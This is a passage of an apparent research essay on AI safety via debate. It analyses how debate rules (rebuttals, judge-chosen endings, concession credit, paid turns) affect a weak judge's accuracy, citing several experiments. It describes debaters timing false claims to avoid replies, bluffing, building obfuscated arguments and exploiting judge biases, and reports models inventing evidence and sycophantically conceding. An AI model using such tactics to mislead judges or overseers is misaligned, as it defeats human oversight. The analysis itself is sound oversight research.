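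Rebuttals had a larger effect when the critic had to attack the solution. Arcadia Alignment tested its proposal-and-critique format with and without a rebuttal from the proposer. It told the critic never to concede that a solution was correct and the proposer never to concede that it was wrong.

The researchers used best-of-*N* selection as a cheap substitute for training. The debater, usually Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. For each question, this took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500. A weaker judge then estimated the probability that each solution was correct, given the debate about it.

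To imitate a proposer under pressure to win, the researchers calculated what would happen if it drew *n* of its *N* solutions at random, with replacement, and kept the one with the highest score. The solution ranked *k*th from the bottom then has a probability of

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

of being the one it keeps. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top-scoring solution has an 18% chance, compared with 2% for a single draw. If the solutions that score well are also more likely to be correct, accuracy rises with *n*. If the judge prefers persuasive mistakes, accuracy falls.

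Adding a rebuttal made the selected solutions more accurate on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It made them less accurate on proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. The rebuttal also increased the proposer's win rate more on the Lean proofs than on the other tasks. It apparently made the proofs more convincing without helping the judge identify the valid ones.

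One possible reason is that the validity of a Lean proof can depend on details such as whether a library theorem exists under a particular name. The judge couldn't look this up or run the proof, so it may have had to choose between two confident assertions. On a programming problem, the proposer could trace its code step by step on the critic's example, which a weak judge can follow more easily.

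The main results come from only 28 questions, chosen because Sonnet 4.6 usually got them wrong. Results were similar on a second set of 30 questions, chosen at random from those it sometimes got right, except that rebuttals helped more on ARC-AGI. Choosing the most persuasive critiques and rebuttals instead of typical ones made no clear difference to accuracy. But the speeches came from a fixed set, so this doesn't test whether a model would learn tactics that work across many questions, such as waiting until the last turn.

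The two sets of results are compatible. A critic that must always attack will make false accusations against correct solutions, which the proposer can correct in its reply. A critic that can agree makes fewer false accusations, so the reply has less to correct. The judge's strength also matters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Training with this weakened judge and a rebuttal produced solutions nearly as accurate as training with the full-strength judge and no rebuttal. Removing the rebuttal would therefore do the most harm when the critic must always attack and the judge is weak.

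Limiting the last speech to replies should preserve most of this benefit. Arcadia Alignment told the proposer to answer the critic's claims one by one, so the proposer's rebuttals already roughly followed the ban. But Arcadia Alignment had no comparison group in which the proposer could also raise new points.

No published experiment appears to compare AI debates with and without the ban. A good test would retrain the critics that learned to wait, using the same four-turn format but filtering new claims out of their last speech. If the ban works, they should raise their objections in the first speech, and the judge should reject fewer correct solutions. They might instead learn to open with vague objections that they can fill in later, or to bluff in reply to whatever the proposer has just said.

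## Letting the judge end the debate

In the booking debate, the critic could hold back its false claim about text order because it knew its second speech would be the last. If the judge had been able to end the debate after the first exchange, the critic would have risked losing before it could use the claim.

### When withholding stops paying

Suppose the debate ends with probability *h* after each turn, whatever the debaters have said. As before, the opponent can rebut a debater's one strong argument with probability *r* if it gets a turn. Nobody can repair an argument after a rebuttal. If the debater makes the argument now, it survives with probability

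*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*) = 1 − (1 − *h*)*r*.

To use it one round later, the debater needs the debate to continue after its own turn and again after the opponent's. The argument then gets made and survives with probability

(1 − *h*)²[1 − (1 − *h*)*r*],

which is smaller for any *h* above zero. If *r* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.2, the argument survives 36% of the time if the debater makes it now and 23% if it waits a round. Waiting doesn't help because the next turn is no more likely to be the last than this one.

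Real debates usually have a maximum length, and this brings back some of the incentive to wait. The debater that speaks last at the maximum can save its argument for that turn, where nobody can reply. If that turn is *k* rounds away, the debate has to continue 2*k* times to reach it, so waiting pays when

(1 − *h*)²ᵏ > 1 − (1 − *h*)*r*.

The table shows how high *h* must be before waiting stops paying.

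| Rounds until the last possible turn | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 32% |
| 2 | 13% | 22% |
| 3 | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 6% | 12% |

A short maximum therefore requires a high *h*. With one round to go and *r* at 0.8, the debate must have about a one in three chance of ending after each turn, so it reaches the last turn less than half the time. A longer maximum allows a lower *h* and leaves more room for replies.

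The model also assumes that *h* stays constant. If a debater can tell that the judge won't end the debate now but has a 90% chance of ending it after the debater's next speech, waiting is again the better choice. With *r* at 0.8, the argument survives 20% of the time if the debater makes it now and 92% of the time if the debater saves it for the next speech.

### Stopping after a turn or after a round

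If the judge can end the debate only after a complete round, the same debater always speaks last. The debaters know who that will be, even though they don't know which round will be the last.

With *h* at 0.2 per turn, a debate has a 36% chance of ending within any two turns. If the judge instead ends the debate only after complete rounds, with a 36% chance each time, the first speaker's argument always gets a reply. It then survives 20% of the time, while the second speaker's argument survives 49% of the time (1 − 0.64 × 0.8). When the debate can end after any turn, each speaker's argument survives 36% of the time.

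The uncertain ending still removes the second speaker's reason to withhold in this version, because waiting a round would cut its 49% to 31%. But the second speaker keeps its unanswered speech and can tailor it to what the opponent has said.

Letting the judge stop the debate after any turn mostly fixes this. The first speaker then also speaks last with probability 1/(2 − *h*), or 56% in the example. However, one debate in five would end before the second debater had spoken. To prevent that, the designer can require one speech from each side before the judge may stop. The second speaker then has the 56% chance of speaking last, and the designer can draw lots to decide who starts.

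Another option is to keep complete rounds but let the judge ask the first speaker for one more reply before stopping. If the judge does this in half of all debates, each side speaks last equally often. But a debater that knows the extra reply is final could save an argument for it. The judge should either not say whether the reply is final or limit it to claims already made in the debate.

### Human debates with an open ending

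*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports the main experiment in which the judge decided when to end the debate. Nineteen people, most of them students on New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. As in the later AI debates about science-fiction stories, the judge couldn't read the story, and one side defended a tempting wrong answer. The software marked which quotations really came from the story.

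A debate went as follows.

1. The judge stated an initial probability for each answer.
2. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge read both statements, commented or asked questions, gave new probabilities, and chose whether to continue.
4. If the judge continued, debater A spoke, then debater B, and the judge had another turn.

The judge saw the two speeches in a round only after both debaters had submitted them, because dishonest debaters tended to take longer and the delay could have revealed who they were. The judge therefore couldn't end the debate between A's speech and B's. After the opening round, B always spoke last. The researchers assigned the answers to A and B at random, so this order didn't favour the correct side overall.

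The judge's score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is 90% sure, and right to be, expects to score −0.47 before the penalty. At 92% this becomes −0.40, so a further round is worth 0.05 even if it makes the judge only two points surer. The debaters' scores had no length penalty, because the researchers didn't want a debater who expected to lose to give up by arguing badly.

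The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who defends the correct answer half the time. They also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. In every setup, a human judge chose when to stop.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human adviser | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
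| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 adviser | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Judges were more accurate with human debate than with a human adviser, and they needed fewer rounds. With GPT-4, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats. A judge who gave each answer a 50% probability at the start and stopped would have scored −1, better than the average in every format except human debate. Another round with the GPT-4 debaters often brought little new evidence because they often repeated themselves. Of the text they quoted, 35% had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters.

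One debate shows how continuing can improve the score. The question was why a Russian spy sold weapons to some Cubans. After the opening statements, the judge gave a probability of 30% to the correct answer, which was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats. This rose to 60% after the second round and 99% after the third, when the judge noticed that B hadn't contested A's evidence. Stopping after the first round would have scored −1.74. Continuing for two more rounds scored −0.11, including a 0.10 penalty for the extra rounds.

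Other judges did stop too soon. In 25% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict (about six debates), the judge had stopped after one round, and in another 8% (about two), immediately after switching sides. The researchers tagged only the wrong verdicts, so the figures don't show how often judges stopped just as early and were right. The researchers suspected that the time and effort of judging another round had acted as a further penalty on top of the 0.05 penalty.

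The experiment doesn't show whether an open ending reduces the last speaker's advantage, because the researchers ran no debates of fixed length. Earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues, with one or two rounds on questions from the same collection, found no significant benefit from debate. The 2023 researchers argued that an open ending keeps debaters honest, since the opponent may always get another turn. But their judges could also ask questions and couldn't see the stories, which the earlier judges could skim, so any of the three changes could explain the better result.

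Later experiments haven't settled the question for AI debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* fixed the number of rounds in advance, as did the self-play experiments described earlier. No published study appears to train AI debaters with a judge who decides when the debate ends, although withholding is most likely to develop during training.

### Claims that end the debate

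In the model, the debate ends at random, but a real judge usually stops when convinced, so a debater can end the debate by convincing the judge. Suppose a false claim persuades the judge to stop at once with probability *c*, and the opponent's reply, if there is one, refutes it with probability *r*. The claim then survives with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*). If *c* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.8, this is 60%, compared with 20% if the opponent always gets a reply. The debater no longer needs to save the claim for the last turn, because making it on any turn may end the debate.

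This could happen in the booking debate. The critic makes its claim about text order in its first speech, and the judge finds the sort on line 6, feels sure, and rules that the program is wrong before the proposer can cite line 3. A judge who can't understand the whole program can't know that this answer exists, and may take the lack of an obvious objection as a sign that nothing is left to say.

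Debaters can also try more directly to influence when the judge stops. The side that is ahead can tell the judge that the matter is settled, and the side that is behind can keep raising doubts until the judge runs out of patience. The human debaters could see the judge's current probabilities, which helped them answer the judge's concerns but also helped them guess when the debate might end. Hiding the probabilities would make the ending harder to predict, but replies would be less focused.

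The researchers who ran the human debates suggested that judges should have to wait at least one more round before ending the debate, both after the opening round and after changing their minds. This would give the proposer a chance to answer the claim about text order. But if the judge records an opinion only after complete rounds, a critic with two false claims can evade the rule. The first claim turns the judge against the program, which triggers another round. In that round, the proposer refutes the first claim and the critic replaces it with the second. The judge's recorded opinion hasn't changed, so the judge may end the debate.

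Applying the rule after every turn closes this gap. The proposer's refutation changes the judge's mind, so the critic gets to reply. If the critic's second claim changes it back, the proposer gets another turn. The judge can end the debate only after a reply from the other side fails to change its opinion.

### Ideal judges and judges with recency bias

A judge who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, isn't misled on average by choosing when to stop. If such a judge expected the next speech to raise its confidence in the proposer, it would already have raised it. A judge at 60% who thinks the next speech will lead to either 80% or 40% must consider the two equally likely. If *p*₀ is the initial probability and *p*_τ is the probability when the judge stops,

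E[*p*_τ] = *p*₀

for any stopping rule based only on what the judge has seen. When the judge stops at 90%, it is right 90% of the time, even if it stops the moment it reaches that figure.

False answers can also win only a limited share of debates. A false answer that starts at even odds must reach odds of 9 to 1 before the judge is 90% confident in it. When the answer is false, these odds stay at 1 on average across debates, because speeches that lower them balance speeches that raise them. The odds can therefore reach 9 in at most one debate in nine, or 11%.

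Such a judge has to know how honest and dishonest debaters behave, including how often they time a claim to avoid a reply. It would give an unanswered claim less weight because the claim may have been timed that way. A judge can be right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident even if the debate was uninformative. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that in the worst case, where competing debaters reveal nothing useful, an ideal judge does no better or worse than it would have without the debate.

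Real judges can do worse than that. Chen and colleagues had pairs of AI models debate whether another model's answer contained an error. In four of six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model working alone, on a measure that penalises missed errors heavily. The debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims. These results show how far an AI judge can be from the ideal one, although the study didn't test when to stop a debate.

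Letting a judge with recency bias choose when to stop is harmful in itself. If the evidence is balanced throughout, but each speech temporarily raises the judge's confidence in that speaker's side to 70%, a judge who stops on reaching 70% will stop after the first speech and favor the first speaker.

- If the judge may stop after any turn, the first speaker wins every debate.
- If the judge may stop only after complete rounds, the second speaker wins every debate.

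An ideal judge would stay at 50%, knowing that the next speech will cancel the effect of the current one. The biased judge ends the debate just when the bias is strongest. If the software instead ended the debate after each turn with probability *h* = 0.2, the first speaker would win 56% of the time, which is much fairer than letting this judge stop when confident. Requiring an opinion to survive a reply would also help. In this case no opinion would survive, so the debate would run to its maximum length, which would at least show that the question was still unsettled.

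### Automatic stopping rules

Developers have also built stopping rules into debates between AI models, usually to save money. An early example is *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), in which an AI judge could end the debate after any round, with a maximum of three, and most debates ended after the first. On a translation task, letting the judge end the debate produced better results than forcing every debate to the same length.

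The negative side always spoke second in these debates, so it had the last word whichever round the judge stopped in. With GPT-4 in every role, the judge chose the negative side 124 times and the affirmative side 67 times, with 9 ties. These counts don't cleanly measure the last speaker's advantage, because the negative side's job was to correct the first answer, and the obvious first answer to these tasks is often wrong.

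*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) uses debate to predict which of two AI-written answers people would prefer. In each round, an advocate for each answer writes a speech, and a judge scores both. The debate ends when the gap between the scores stops changing, or when it reaches a limit on rounds or on tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. A panel of AI jurors then votes on the winner. Since the advocates write simultaneously, stopping after a complete round doesn't favour either side.

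Of 1,200 debates, 58% stopped by the second round, and the rule used 40% fewer tokens than five fixed rounds. Continuing the stopped debates changed only 6% of verdicts, mostly ties. Harrasse and colleagues say that stopping early maintained 92% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with their main results, where the highest accuracy is 86.3%. A version with one round and three advocates per answer reached 85.1% at about two-thirds of the cost, so extra rounds added little accuracy even with early stopping.

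The savings depend on whether the judge's scores are informative. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) adapts a classical statistical test. Three models discuss a question, and after each round a judge scores how closely they agree, from 0 to 1. The software uses 40 earlier questions to estimate how likely that score would be in a useful discussion and in one that needs to continue. It adds the logarithm of the ratio of these two likelihoods to a running total, and stops the discussion when the total rises above 2.94 or falls below −2.94, the limits for a 5% error rate in each direction.

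On school mathematics problems, nearly every discussion stopped after one round. This cut the number of model calls from 15 to about 4, while accuracy fell from 99% to 97%, or roughly four questions in 200. On multiple-choice questions across many subjects, the judge gave right and wrong answers about the same scores, so the total barely moved. As a result, 99.5% of discussions ran to the limit of eight rounds and used 2.1 times as much computation as five fixed rounds. The 40 earlier questions can reveal in advance that a judge is too weak in this way. But agreement is a poor signal in AI debate, because the two sides have a strong incentive to keep disagreeing.

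Developers can also train the model that decides when to stop. Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Moderator*, rewarded a moderator for stopping the debate once a model had proposed the correct answer, and for then giving that answer itself. With Llama 3.1 8B in every role, training raised accuracy on the same kind of multiple-choice questions from 61.6% to 67.2%. With a Qwen model, accuracy fell slightly, from 70.6% to 69.8%. These figures don't separate the effect of training on when the moderator stops from its effect on which answer it chooses.

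This reward wouldn't suit a debate where one side defends the correct answer from the start, because it would teach the moderator to stop immediately. The problem can be avoided with a reward like the human judges' score, which is based on the final verdict and includes a small penalty for each extra round.

A more cautious rule lets the system decline to decide. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) compares the current debate with the most similar earlier ones whose correct answers are known, and makes a conservative estimate of the chance that the current answer is right. The debate stops once this estimate is high enough, and if it never is, the system defers. Under certain assumptions, this keeps the chance of acting on a wrong answer below a chosen limit. One assumption is that similar debates are similarly reliable. This may fail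 in self-play training, because debaters that learn to exploit the judge can make a wrong answer look like the right ones in earlier debates. Developers would need to keep adding recent debates with known answers as the debaters improve.

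## Debating until one side concedes or declines to reply

When the judge decides when to stop, a debater with a good answer may never get to give it. Other rules leave the ending to the debaters. A debate can then end in three ways:

- One debater concedes, admitting that it is wrong.
- Both debaters say they have nothing to add.
- One debater could buy another turn with part of its score, but declines.

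In each case, the last speech goes unanswered only because the opponent chose not to answer it. In the booking debate, the proposer would take another turn and cite line 3 to rebut the false claim about text order. The critic would gain nothing by saving the claim for later, because the proposer could still answer it.

The three endings give the judge different information. A sincere concession is evidence about the answer. If both debaters fall silent, the judge learns that they have run out of arguments, which may leave the question open. A debater that declines to accept the charge for replying may have a good reply but consider the charge too high.

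### Why a losing debater keeps talking

Irving and colleagues' vacation example ends when one debater resigns. But in a zero-sum game, resigning means certain loss. If one more speech has even a 2% chance of persuading the judge and carries no penalty, the debater should give it. The opponent then has to reply in case the judge believes the new speech, and the debate continues until something external stops it.

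Under the reward that Kenton and colleagues used in training, a critic could earn more by bluffing than by honestly confirming a solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. A bluff that won a single vote earned the critic 0.125, while an honest confirmation that convinced the judge earned nothing.

Scoring each speech separately doesn't solve the problem if the game remains zero-sum. The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* considers a judge who moves one point from the opponent to the speaker after every convincing speech. A debater that tells a convincing lie gains a point and, at worst, loses it again when the opponent refutes the lie. If the debate has a 10% chance of ending before the reply, the lie earns at least 0.1 points on average, while conceding earns none.

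### Making it pay to concede

The essay proposes a different scoring rule:

- A debater gets 1 point when its speech appears to defeat the opponent's last argument.
- It gets 0 for conceding or for an unconvincing speech.
- It loses 2 points when the opponent appears to defeat its argument.

With a 10% chance of an early end, a debater who tells a convincing lie that the opponent would always refute scores 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so conceding is better. When early endings are rare, an argument is worth making only if the probability *q* that the opponent would refute it, given a turn, is below one half.

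In the booking debate, the critic gets 1 point for its claim about text order and the proposer loses 2. The proposer then cites line 3, so it gets 1 point and the critic loses 2. The critic concedes, and both finish on −1. Both would have finished on 0 if the critic had conceded at the start, so the false claim leaves the honest proposer, as well as the critic, one point worse off.

The rule also lets both debaters be honest, provided they can concede without being penalised. In ordinary debate, one side often has to defend a wrong answer, so a developer with a tool for detecting lies couldn't penalise every lie without putting that side at a severe disadvantage. However, honest debaters would concede almost immediately, so training would include few long debates in which they could practise refuting lies.

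More seriously, the penalty also discourages true objections. A critic that has found a real error should stay silent if it expects the proposer to explain the error away more than half the time. The proposer could then submit wrong programs unchallenged. Vojtech Kovarik, whose views the essay discusses, had warned that departing from zero-sum rewards might lead debaters to go easy on each other. In his example, pointing out a flaw raises a debater's chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If both sides lose when the judge is confused, the debater does better to keep quiet.

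The essay's author later gave up much of the case for this scoring, after a commenter pointed out that no scoring rule can single out honesty if every argument, true or false, has a convincing reply. The remaining hope is that convincing replies to true arguments are harder to find than replies to false ones, so that training reaches honest play first.

A simpler option is to keep a single verdict at the end and give partial credit for conceding. If a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a concession *k*, a debater should concede whenever its chance of winning is below *k*. That chance depends on the judge as well as the truth, so an honest debater may give up a correct answer if the judge favors the wrong one.

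In proposer-critic debate, the right credit can still greatly increase the proposer's incentive to be correct. In the earlier example, the judge rejects 95% of wrong solutions and 80% of correct ones. If the critic can tell which are which and the credit *k* is 0.9, it attacks the wrong solutions and concedes the correct ones. A correct solution then always wins and a wrong one wins 5% of the time, so the proposer's incentive rises from 0.15 to 0.95.

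With *k* at 0.5, the critic would still attack everything, and with *k* at 0.96 it would concede everything. *k* has to lie between the two rejection rates, which the developer can't measure without knowing the right answers. Those rates also change as the critic improves. If the critic becomes equally good at defeating correct and wrong solutions, no value of *k* will make it attack only the wrong ones.

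### Charging for another turn

The designer can penalize a debater for continuing instead of rewarding it for stopping. Barnes and Christiano list such a rule, called recursion payments, in *Debate update* (2020). In their debates, each side states claims and can object to the other's, and the next round focuses on one disputed claim. The winner of the final round wins the debate.

In one version of these debates, a random draw decided which side chose the next claim. A dishonest debater could keep steering the debate back to the same question so that it never reached a claim the judge could check.

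1. At the end of each round, both debaters state whether they are willing to give up a small part of their score for another round.
2. If neither is willing, the debate ends.
3. If only one is willing, it pays and chooses which claim to debate next.
4. If both are willing, a random draw selects one of them to pay and choose.

When a debater gives up points to add a round, both sides speak in that round, so the debater who added it doesn't get the last word. The rule also discourages circular arguments, because a debater that keeps adding rounds without reaching a claim the judge accepts loses points for nothing. This only works if the judge distrusts any claim still in dispute. Otherwise the honest side would have to give up points to expose each circular argument.

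In a debate without this structure, the designer could allow individual replies in exchange for a deduction from the debater's score. Suppose a win is worth 1 and each reply deducts 0.05. A debater whose reply would raise its chance of winning by 0.20 makes the reply and gains 0.15 on average. If the reply would raise that chance by only 0.03, the debater doesn't make it, and the opponent's error goes unanswered.

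The penalty for replying therefore limits what a debater can gain from a late false claim. If a reply would certainly undo the claim, the opponent will leave it unanswered only when it is worth less than 0.05. Splitting a large falsehood into many small ones in the same speech doesn't avoid this limit, because one reply can answer several.

The price also has to discourage bluffing. Suppose a false claim shifts the chance of winning by *g* if it stands, and a reply refutes it with probability *r*. The honest side buys a reply when *rg* is more than the price. The dishonest side, expecting that reply, buys a turn to bluff when (1 − *r*)*g* is more than the price. A price between these two amounts pays for the refutation but not for the bluff:

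(1 − *r*)*g* < price < *rg*.

If *g* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.8, any price between 0.12 and 0.48 works. A price of 0.05 would be too low, because a bluff would still be worth making. If *r* is below one half, no price works, because a bluff is worth more than a refutation. Charging for turns thus relies on debate's original assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

Who receives the payment also matters. If it went to the opponent, a debater could profit by making errors just large enough to be worth correcting.

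### When the payments consume the prize

If both debaters can always find something convincing to say, a debate with a penalty for each turn becomes a war of attrition, a game that the biologist John Maynard Smith developed in the 1970s to study contests between animals. Two players compete for a prize, and both accumulate penalties until one of them quits and loses the contest.

In the debate version, the judge sides with whoever spoke last, and each extra turn costs 0.05. The debater that is behind can quit and get 0, or pay 0.05 in the hope that its opponent will quit next. If both sometimes quit and sometimes continue, they must expect the same reward from either choice. This happens when each quits with probability *q*, where

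*q* × 1 = 0.05.

Each debater therefore quits on 5% of its turns. Together they take 0.95/0.05 = 19 extra turns on average and lose 0.95 in fees while competing for a prize worth 1. Each wins about half the time, whichever side is right.

Lowering the price of a turn doesn't help. At a price of 0.01, the debaters buy 99 turns on average and spend 0.99, because the lower price makes them more willing to continue. The judge then has five times as much extra text to read.

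The game has other equilibria, in which one debater never quits and the other's best response is to give up immediately. The debater that never quits then wins without having to sustain a long debate. Nothing in the rules makes it the honest one, so training could reward persistence instead of truth.

An honest debater can escape this contest if the judge stays convinced by its refutations. Once the proposer has cited line 3 and the judge has checked it, the critic may have no other claim that the judge would believe. Another turn would then waste the fee, so the critic should stop.

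### Why a maximum length restores the last turn

The judge's time, the developer's budget and the amount of text a model can read all limit how long a real debate can continue. If the debaters know this limit, they can work backwards from it.

In the extreme case, the judge sides with the last speaker. Suppose the critic gives the last free speech, and the debaters then take turns choosing whether to buy an extra speech, starting with the proposer.

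- If they can buy at most one turn, the proposer buys it and wins.
- If they can buy two, the proposer doesn't buy the first, because the critic would buy the second. The critic wins.
- If they can buy three, the proposer buys the first. The critic won't answer, because the proposer would buy the third. The proposer wins.

The winner depends on whether the maximum number of turns is odd or even, not on the quality of the program. An observer who sees a debater decline to reply might conclude that it had no answer, when it had worked out that answering was pointless.

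A rising penalty for extra turns creates the same kind of limit. If the penalty is 0.05 for the first extra turn and doubles each time, it is 0.80 for the fifth and 1.60 for the sixth, which is more than a win is worth. Neither debater would take the sixth, so the fifth is the last possible turn.

The designer could instead declare a draw if the two sides still disagree when the debate reaches its maximum length. This removes the reward for speaking last, but a debater that would otherwise lose then has a reason to prolong the debate. A hidden, randomly chosen limit prevents the debaters from planning backwards from the final turn, though one of them still speaks last.

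### Arguments that neither side can finish checking

Even patient debaters with a generous limit can get stuck on an obfuscated argument. In the cases Barnes and Christiano describe, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which of the many steps are false. The honest debater can say only that there must be an error somewhere.

They illustrate this with a very large number called RSA-2048. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number isn't prime, without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks some value *X* and claims that the number has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which one to attack without knowing something about the factors, which are far too hard to find. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge could learn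 that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim *F*. The debater picks another claim *A* that seems about 50% likely to be true, then asserts that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if *A* is true and the first if *A* is false. An opponent that doesn't know whether *A* is true can't tell which to challenge. The debater can defend each assertion with a similar pair, and so on. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 steps and only one is false. An opponent that guesses which branch to follow at each split has a one in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

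Charging for turns can make this worse. Suppose an argument has *n* steps, exactly one of them is false, and the honest debater wins only by finding it. Each payment of 0.05 lets it check one step. Checking in random order until it finds the error costs, on average,

0.05 × (*n* + 1)/2.

With 39 steps, this comes to 1, the full value of winning. If the argument is any longer, the honest debater does better by declining to reply and losing. The false argument then stands, as the rule was designed to work, even though the honest debater had good reason to believe it was false.

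The judge can't just reject long arguments, because many honest arguments are long, and a dishonest debater can claim that an honest argument contains an error that the debater can't locate. Barnes and Christiano began writing out two honest arguments for the physics questions they used with human debaters. There were already around 30 claims with less than half of each argument written out. For the individual claims at the bottom, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident in a single claim to favour the honest side.

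Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this problem, and adding more turns doesn't address it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has since published work on prover-estimator debate, a format that aims to address the problem by changing how debaters break a question into parts.

### Whether models know when they are losing

A debater will concede at the right time only if it has a realistic idea of its chances. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested how realistically ten language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, judge their chances. The models held 60 debates on six policy questions. Each debate had three rounds, and both sides spoke simultaneously in each round. After each speech, each model privately stated its chance of winning. Since only one side can win, the stated chances should average 50%.

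| Debaters | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished by putting their chance of winning at 75% or more. Each model was more confident at the end, after reading two of its opponent's speeches, than before reading any. Telling the models that their chance was 50% made them much more realistic at the start, but their confidence still rose as they debated.

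Partial credit would give debaters like these little reason to concede. A debater that estimates its chance of winning at 83% should refuse any credit below 0.83. If both sides estimate their chances at 75% or more, the designer would have to offer each of them at least 0.75 to concede, although only one can win.

Overconfidence could also lead a debater to stop too early when turns cost money. A proposer that wrongly believes it is 97% certain to win thinks a reply can add at most 0.03, so it won't pay 0.05 for one. It would leave a damaging false claim unanswered even if it had a good reply.

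The models could not concede or buy turns in this experiment, and nobody had trained them to win debates. A stated percentage is also weaker evidence than a choice that affects the reward. The result shows that these 2025 models were poor at judging their own position, which is a separate obstacle from the incentive to keep talking.

### Models that agree too readily

Models that debate to reach a joint answer can have the opposite problem of agreeing too readily, known as sycophancy. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that sycophancy can end disagreement before the models reach the correct answer, and that accuracy was then lower than for a single model working alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) likewise identified conformity as one of three ways communication between models can worsen their reasoning, and found that the importance of each depends on the model.

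If a model tends to give in when its opponent sounds confident, its concession would be weak evidence that it was wrong. When the honest side concedes for this reason, the debate ends early with a false answer, and the judge sees no remaining dispute.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tried to stop models from abandoning correct answers for wrong ones by promising them, in the prompt, a payoff for being correct. The idea came from political science, where offering people money for correct answers had reduced the effect of party loyalty on what they said. The promise didn't appear to reduce the number of times models switched to a wrong answer.

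That was only an instruction, and the models were not trained with a reward for conceding. The critic trained by Kenton and colleagues was influenced more by its reward than by its prompt, so actually rewarding concessions in training could have a much larger effect than promising a reward. It could also lead debaters to concede when they should not.

Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposer but didn't reward it for doing so. Kenton and colleagues report that debate helped in that work only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. A judge can learn little from a concession by a critic that knows less than the judge does.

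None of these experiments trained a debater with a reward for conceding. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues used known answers to train a critic to convince the judge. The critic learned slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy and too hard to change. With a judge like that, a critic trained to concede correct solutions might also learn slowly, unless a concession ended the debate without a verdict.

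## The rules compared on one example, and combined

No experiment has tested all these rules on the same debates, so this section compares them using an invented example. The numbers are illustrative, and a different judge or task could change them a lot.

### One debate under each rule

One debater defends the true answer, and the other, the liar, defends a false one. Each saves a claim for its last speech. The judge is right 70% of the time when every late claim is answered. An unanswered false claim lowers the judge's accuracy by 20 percentage points, an unanswered true claim raises it by 5, and the two effects add.

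One way to get 20 and 5 is to suppose that an unrefuted claim moves accuracy by 25 points, and that a reply refutes 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones. Avoiding a reply is then worth 0.8 × 25 = 20 points to the liar and 0.2 × 25 = 5 points to the honest side. The example therefore relies on the assumption, as debate itself does, that lies are easier to refute than truths.

- If the liar speaks last, accuracy is 70 − 20 = 50%.
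- If the honest side speaks last, it is 70 + 5 = 75%.
- With a random order, it is (50 + 75)/2 = 62.5%.
- With simultaneous last speeches, it is 70 − 20 + 5 = 55%.
- With a random order and a ban that catches three quarters of late claims, the effects shrink to −5 and +1.25, so accuracy is (65 + 71.25)/2, or about 68%.
- If the debaters argue in both orders and the designer keeps only verdicts that agree, both are right on 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% of questions and both are wrong on 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5%. The designer keeps half the questions, and 75% of those verdicts are correct.

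The last result assumes that the two verdicts are independent. If the same questions instead mislead the judge in both orders as often as possible, the verdicts agree on 75% of questions and are right on only 67% of those.

The designer of a proposer-critic debate doesn't know which side is honest, so they can only assign the last speech by role. If 80% of proposed programs are correct, the proposer is usually honest, and letting it speak last gives an accuracy of 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%. Letting the critic speak last gives 55%. But when the proposer speaks last, the judge accepts half of the wrong programs.

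Who speaks last doesn't change the proposer's incentive to write correct programs. When the proposer speaks last, it wins 75% of the time with a correct program and 50% with a wrong one. When the critic speaks last, the proposer wins 50% of the time with a correct program and 25% with a wrong one. Either way, a correct program raises the proposer's chance of winning by 25 percentage points. This gain falls to 10 points with simultaneous last speeches and rises to about 36 with a random order and the ban.

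### Why simultaneous speeches do worse here

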